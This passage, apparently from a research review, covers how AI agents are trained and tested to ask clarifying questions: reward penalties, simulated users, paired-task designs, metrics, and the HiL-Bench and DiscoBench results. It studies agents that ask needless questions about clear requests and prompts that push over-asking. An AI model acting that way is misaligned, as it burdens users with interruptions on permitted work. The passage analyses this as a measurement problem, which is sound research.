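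Asking the user would rarely help with these questions, since someone who wants to know how much protection copper horse armour gives presumably doesn't know. But training a model to ask carries the same danger, since the model could learn to ask about everything.

### The mix of complete and incomplete tasks

A model needs complete tasks in its training to learn when a question is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on requests that a simulated user had deliberately made ambiguous, which may be one reason the model asked for clarification on so many clear questions. About half of the CRITIC-math examples were incomplete, as were 60% of the questions in the SURE training data. In the shopping task, the model needed to ask a question in a third of the conversations.

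A high share of incomplete tasks gives the model more practice at asking, but it can also teach the model to expect missing information. Suppose some vague wording is four times as common in incomplete requests as in complete ones. If 60% of the training requests are incomplete, a request with this wording has an 86% probability of being incomplete (odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1). If only 10% of real requests are incomplete, the probability is 31% (odds of 4 to 9). With the simple reward for asking described earlier, a model that can solve 80% of complete problems should ask when this probability exceeds 44%. A model that still relies on the 86% estimate from training would therefore ask in real use, when it should answer.

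A developer can keep the extra practice and correct for the mix by giving complete tasks more weight in the reward. In this example, each complete task should count 13.5 times as much as each incomplete one, which is the real odds of a complete task (9 to 1) divided by the training odds (2 to 3).

A model may also need extra examples of rare kinds of incomplete task. In the shopping task, only 162 of about 11,000 training conversations needed exactly three questions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy added 18,600 synthetic conversations that needed one to three questions. The imitation model's accuracy then rose from 71% to 88% on a sample of test conversations that needed at least two. The model had learned whether to ask at all from only 150 conversations, but that decision was unusually easy because the list contained a single item whenever the request was clear.

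### The price of a question

In the shopping task, a right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one, and each question subtracts 0.1 points. A question therefore increases the expected score if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. A larger penalty would suit a user who is busy or has to look up the information the model asks for.

SpeakRL has no penalty for asking questions, and *Reasoning While Asking* gives a model the full efficiency score for its first question. CIGAsk penalizes a model for asking about a clear request, but not for asking a second or third question about an ambiguous one. None of these rewards accounts for whether a question takes the user two seconds or ten minutes to answer.

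Imitation sets no explicit penalty for asking. As Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out, it treats a needless question and a wrong answer as the same kind of error, a departure from the example. To change how readily the model asks, a developer has to produce new examples. With reinforcement learning, the developer can change one number and train again, but the trained model will still apply the same penalty to every user. Li and colleagues compared CIGAsk with *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-Play* (2025), in which a penalty setting controls how much the model asks. That setting could let one model ask a casual user fewer questions than a user with a legal contract.

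### How realistic the simulated user is

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, so researchers use simulated users in place of people. These users are unusually helpful. In CIGAsk, GPT-4o plays the user and has access to the exact meaning of the request. In the shopping task, a script answers every valid question correctly. A model trained only with such users may learn to rely on better answers than real people can give.

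A simulated user may also know things that a real one wouldn't. Chen and colleagues tested their model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The model answered 25.6% correctly when Llama 3.1 8B played the user and 45.5% when GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini could answer 81.4% of the questions by itself. The trained model was probably getting facts from GPT-4o-mini, whereas a person who asks a trivia question usually doesn't know the answer.

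In SpeakRL, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, rated the questions and played the user in the tests, so the agent may have learned to ask questions that suit Claude but might be less clear to people.

Chen and colleagues had eight members of their research group compare their model with others on school problems that lacked a premise, without knowing which model was which. The participants preferred it to the original reasoning model in 52% of comparisons and preferred the original in 20%; the rest were ties. Against an ordinary model, the figures were 35% and 22%. These results are encouraging, but every problem was incomplete, so the participants never saw the needless questions that the model asks about clear requests.

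Developers could make simulated users more realistic by giving them only the facts a person in that position would know. Some could give vague replies, change their minds or say they don't know. The model could then learn when a second question is worth asking, and when to stop asking and state an assumption.

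## Testing whether a model asks at the right times

An overly helpful simulated user can distort a test as well as training, and so can a poor choice of tasks or measures. QuestBench has models pick a question from a list, and AbstentionBench counts refusals and questions together, so neither shows whether a model interrupts the user at the right moments while it works. A test of that should include both tasks that give all the necessary information and tasks that leave some out, and it should record how well the model does when it can't ask.

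### A test with paired tasks

Each task needs two versions that differ by one fact. The complete version of the report task might request "the first fiscal quarter, July to September", and the incomplete version just "the first quarter". A model that asks a question in both cases probably has a general habit of asking, while one that asks only in the second has noticed the gap. The tester runs each model under four conditions:

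- **Full information:** the model gets the complete version and can't ask.
- **Never ask:** the model gets the incomplete version and can't ask.
- **Always ask:** the model gets either version and must ask something before it acts.
- **Free choice:** the model gets either version and decides for itself.

Let S be the success rate in each condition, counting only the incomplete versions where the model is free to choose. Then

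share of the loss recovered = (S_free − S_never) / (S_full − S_never)

Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks with full information. When information is missing, it solves 30% if it can't ask and 60% if it can choose to ask, so the option to ask recovers 30 of the 50 percentage points lost, or 60%. If it solves 75% of the incomplete tasks when it has to ask, it can evidently word a useful question and use the reply, so its main fault is failing to ask when it has the choice.

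The tester should vary the thinking budget and the penalty for each question separately, for example by combining three effort settings with three penalties. The prompt can state the penalty, such as 1, 5 or 20 points off a task worth 100. A sensible model asks less as the penalty rises, and first drops the questions whose answers it could guess. The effect of more thinking is harder to predict, because it might reveal more gaps or lead the model to settle on a guess. More thinking doesn't reliably improve the work, either. Narayanan (2025) reports in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that raising the reasoning effort reduced agents' accuracy more often than not.

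On long tasks, the tester should also count the actions dependent on the missing fact that the model took before asking, because late answers generally helped less in the timing experiments.

### How each measure can mislead

The simplest measure is the ask rate, the share of tasks in which the model asks anything. Three others describe the questions themselves:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

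recall = gaps covered by a relevant question / all gaps

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tester can also count tokens and successful tasks, or subtract a penalty from the success count for each question to reflect the burden on the user. The invented results below are for 100 complete tasks and 100 incomplete tasks that each lack one fact. To get the net score, subtract 0.1 for each question from the number of successes, then divide the result by 200.

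| Model | Ask rate | Questions (relevant) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Success | Tokens per task | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always guesses | 0% | 0 | – | 0% | 0 | 65% | 4,000 | 0.65 |
| B: asks about everything | 100% | 600 (95) | 16% | 95% | 0.27 | 87% | 9,000 | 0.57 |
| C: asks at the wrong times | 40% | 80 (16) | 20% | 16% | 0.18 | 68% | 5,000 | 0.64 |
| D: asks selectively | 40% | 80 (72) | 90% | 72% | 0.80 | 84% | 6,000 | 0.80 |
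| E: asks well, uses replies badly | 40% | 80 (76) | 95% | 76% | 0.84 | 52% | 3,000 | 0.48 |

The ask rate doesn't distinguish between models C, D and E. Model B has the best recall and success rate, but it interrupts the user three times per task. Model E does best on precision, F1 and token use, although it completes the fewest tasks.

The net score correctly ranks D first, but B would score higher than D if the charge per question were below about 0.012 points. The net score also ranks A above B and C, even though A solved its incomplete tasks by luck. A tester should therefore report all these measures and show success on complete and incomplete tasks separately.

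### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent test built at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs, and half are database questions that the agent answers by writing an SQL query. Each task contains three to five "blockers", gaps that prevent a correct solution. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% ambiguities and 22% contradictions. One database task asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asks for statistics on northern California schools but names schools in the south.

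Agents usually have to explore before they can see these gaps. In the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The researchers also tried to make the gaps impossible to guess. They rejected gaps that a common default, such as three retries, would fill, and kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking. At least one model also had to solve close to 90% of tasks when it had all the facts.

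To ask a question, the agent calls a tool run by Llama 3.3 70B. The tool returns the missing information if the question targets a blocker, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. The main score, Ask-F1, is the F1 measure defined above. If an agent asks 50 questions and only four are relevant, covering four of five blockers, it has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Success in the next table is Pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

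| Model and task type | Success with full information | Success when free to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
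| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions per SQL task, and many were too broad to count as relevant.

The fall in success makes the models look worse at asking than they were, because one missed blocker is enough to fail a task. An SQL task has about four blockers. If Claude had an independent 61.2% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would resolve all four at least once about 36% of the time, close to its actual 39.3%.

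Pass@3 can also hide how unreliable an agent is. An agent with a 14% chance of success per attempt would succeed three times in a row on only about 0.3% of tasks. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* likewise found that every model it tested had a substantial gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time.

### Training on the HiL-Bench score

Trinh and colleagues used a version of their score to train Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The reward was 0.3 for each relevant question and -0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus the share of blockers the model had found by the end. The researchers trained one copy on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both types. Each copy improved in precision, recall and task success on the type of task it had trained on. Ask-F1 also improved on the other type, which suggests the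 models learned something more general than a list of typical SQL gaps.

The reward strongly favours asking. In a task with four blockers, a relevant question earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and an irrelevant one loses 0.1, so asking is worthwhile if the chance of hitting a new blocker is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. Every training task had blockers, and the reward ignored whether the agent finished the work. The experiment shows that training can improve asking on tasks with blockers, but not whether the model would avoid asking needless questions on tasks without them.

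### Later HiL-Bench results

An agent's software and instructions can affect its score as much as its model does. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex software with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With default settings, Codex solved 7% of tasks and Claude Code solved 3%. With instructions tuned to encourage questions, Codex solved 53% and Claude Code 15%.

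The version that worked best for Codex warned the agent that it would fail if it didn't ask, and told it not to rely on answers that were only implicit in the code. In everyday work, that instruction could lead the agent to ask many questions it could have answered itself. HiL-Bench would count these only as lower precision, because it scores questions only on incomplete tasks.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with a score of 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The margins of error are more than 4 points, so these three are practically tied. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32 and GPT-5.4 scored 9.67.

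These numbers are probably Pass@3, since GPT-5.4 also solved 9% of tasks in the original paper. But Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 in the ranking and scored 24% in the paper, so something about the test may have changed. Within the current ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 still scores twice as high as Opus 4.6. A single success score doesn't show whether the newer models ask better questions or just more of them.

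### DiscoBench: how a wrong guess spreads

Search agents face a similar problem when a vague description fits several things. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench from 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguities of four kinds:

- **Entity (38%):** several things fit the description, such as two games by one studio that both won an award.
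- **Factual error (27%):** the user has a detail wrong, such as calling the Netherlands the "Land of Hajimi" instead of the "Land of Windmills".
- **Version (24%):** the answer depends on a date or edition, such as which of a footballer's two substitutions in March and April the user means.
- **Criteria (11%):** a ranking could use different standards. The "top three beer festivals" include Munich if the list covers the world and Harbin if it covers only China.

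One task starts from an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games. The agent has to find the game that came before it, that game's publisher, an award-winning game from the same publisher, and then a date in that game's history. The user means *My Time at Sandrock*, but *My Time at Portia* also won an award. An agent that chooses *Portia* can still find a publisher and continue, so it gets no sign that every later search concerns the wrong company. The correct publisher has three award-winning games, so an agent that guessed at random both times would have a 1 in 6 chance of choosing both games correctly.

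The benchmark's simulated user confirms each correct intermediate answer and ends the run after a wrong one, so the agent can't keep building on a mistake. The result shows where the agent went wrong, but not how much work it would have wasted or whether it would have noticed the mistake later. Real users also rarely confirm every step.

Tao and colleagues tested 11 models with a "neutral" prompt and a "guided" one that warned of possible ambiguity. The table gives results for five of the models. Detection F1 measures whether the model asked about the right ambiguities and didn't ask about clear steps.

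| Model | Success, neutral | Success, guided | Detection F1, neutral | Detection F1, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 61.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 64.5% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 16.0% | 51.8% |

Removing the ambiguities raised Gemini's success rate from 40.8% to 81.0%, so ambiguity caused much of the difficulty. The neutral prompt still told models to ask when their search results couldn't identify a unique answer, so they would probably ask even less with an ordinary prompt.

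On 146 ambiguous steps that nine models all reached, agents that searched and then asked were right 93.4% of the time. Agents that guessed were right 56.5% of the time after at most three searches and 51.9% of the time after more. Tao and colleagues conclude that searching heavily without asking often does worse than guessing quickly. But agents may search longer on harder steps, which could explain the small difference between the two guessing groups.

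Raising Doubao's reasoning effort from medium to high increased the share of ambiguities it caught from 37.2% to 47.3%. GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite in the earlier tests, asking very few questions at higher effort. A search agent that thinks longer may compare more candidates and so notice that several fit, but the Doubao result is only one comparison with one model.

### Lucky guesses and hedged answers

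More than half of the quick guesses in DiscoBench were right, and its step-by-step score counts them as passes. To check for missing details that could be guessed, Tao and colleagues had a model attempt each of 314 candidate tasks from memory, then again with a search tool but no chance to ask. They removed 78 tasks, mostly because common sense was enough to spot a factual error. But they kept tasks that the model could solve without asking, unless those tasks had another fault.

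Pairing identical requests that have different hidden answers would expose lucky guesses. In one copy of the report task, the user wants the fiscal quarter, and in the other, the calendar quarter. If a model must solve both copies to score, one that always picks the fiscal quarter fails, and one that guesses at random passes only 25% of the time.

HiL-Bench tries to remove every gap that a model could fill by guessing. Doing so creates a different problem, because asking is then always the right response to a gap. A good test should keep some gaps that nearly everyone would fill the same way, and count questions about them as needless.

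Hedged answers can also inflate the results if a judge counts them as questions. For example, "Assuming you mean July to September, revenue rose 4%" states an assumption but is not a question. If a model asks about 40 of 100 gaps and hedges on another 30, the judge would report a recall of 70% instead of 40%. HiL-Bench and DiscoBench largely avoid this by giving the agent a separate tool for questions.

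Even with such a tool, a judge has to decide which questions are relevant. On a sample labelled by people, the HiL-Bench judge had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected about one good question in eleven. It also matches each question to at most one blocker, so an agent that puts three questions in one message gets credit and an answer for only one, even though a busy user may prefer a single message.

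### Simulated users compared with people

HiL-Bench's simulated user is stricter than a person in rejecting broad questions, but more helpful because it knows the exact answer to every blocker and replies at once, however often the agent asks. In DiscoBench, Gemini 3 Flash plays the user and also judges each step, so one misunderstanding can affect both the conversation and the score.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of simulated users with people, and it covers customer service. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, and 31 simulated users were then given the same tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Simulated users also tended to give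 details such as order numbers before the agent asked. A test with such users could therefore make an agent that rarely asks look better than it is.

The study also casts doubt on automatic scoring. The benchmark's program marks a task as successful if the final database matches the expected one. When the program failed a run, people considered it successful 70.6% of the time, and when it passed a run, they considered it a failure or only a partial success 33% of the time. People's judgement isn't always better, since some may have been satisfied without noticing a mistake, but the two measures aren't interchangeable.

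Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used only 18 shop tasks but recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American speakers of standard English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results also predicted the second group's results less accurately.

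On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with American participants 30.8% of the time. Selection probably explains part of that difference, since the agent would tend to do better on any new attempt at tasks chosen because it had failed them five times. Selection is less likely to explain the drop on tasks with 60% simulated success, where the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

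Checks on simulated users also have weaknesses. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or giving every requirement at the start. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six, and their combined scores even favoured users that approved broken work. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers designed those checks after finding these gaps. They also compared six simulated users with 351 real sessions, and no simulated user was best on every kind of check.

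None of these studies tested whether agents ask real people at the right times. In the customer service studies, people also acted out written instructions, so they knew exactly what they were supposed to want.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. To test whether an agent asks at the right times, those people should bring their own tasks and rate each question as useful or needless. With 100 sessions, a success rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large failure. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two agents would take about 1,500 sessions with each.
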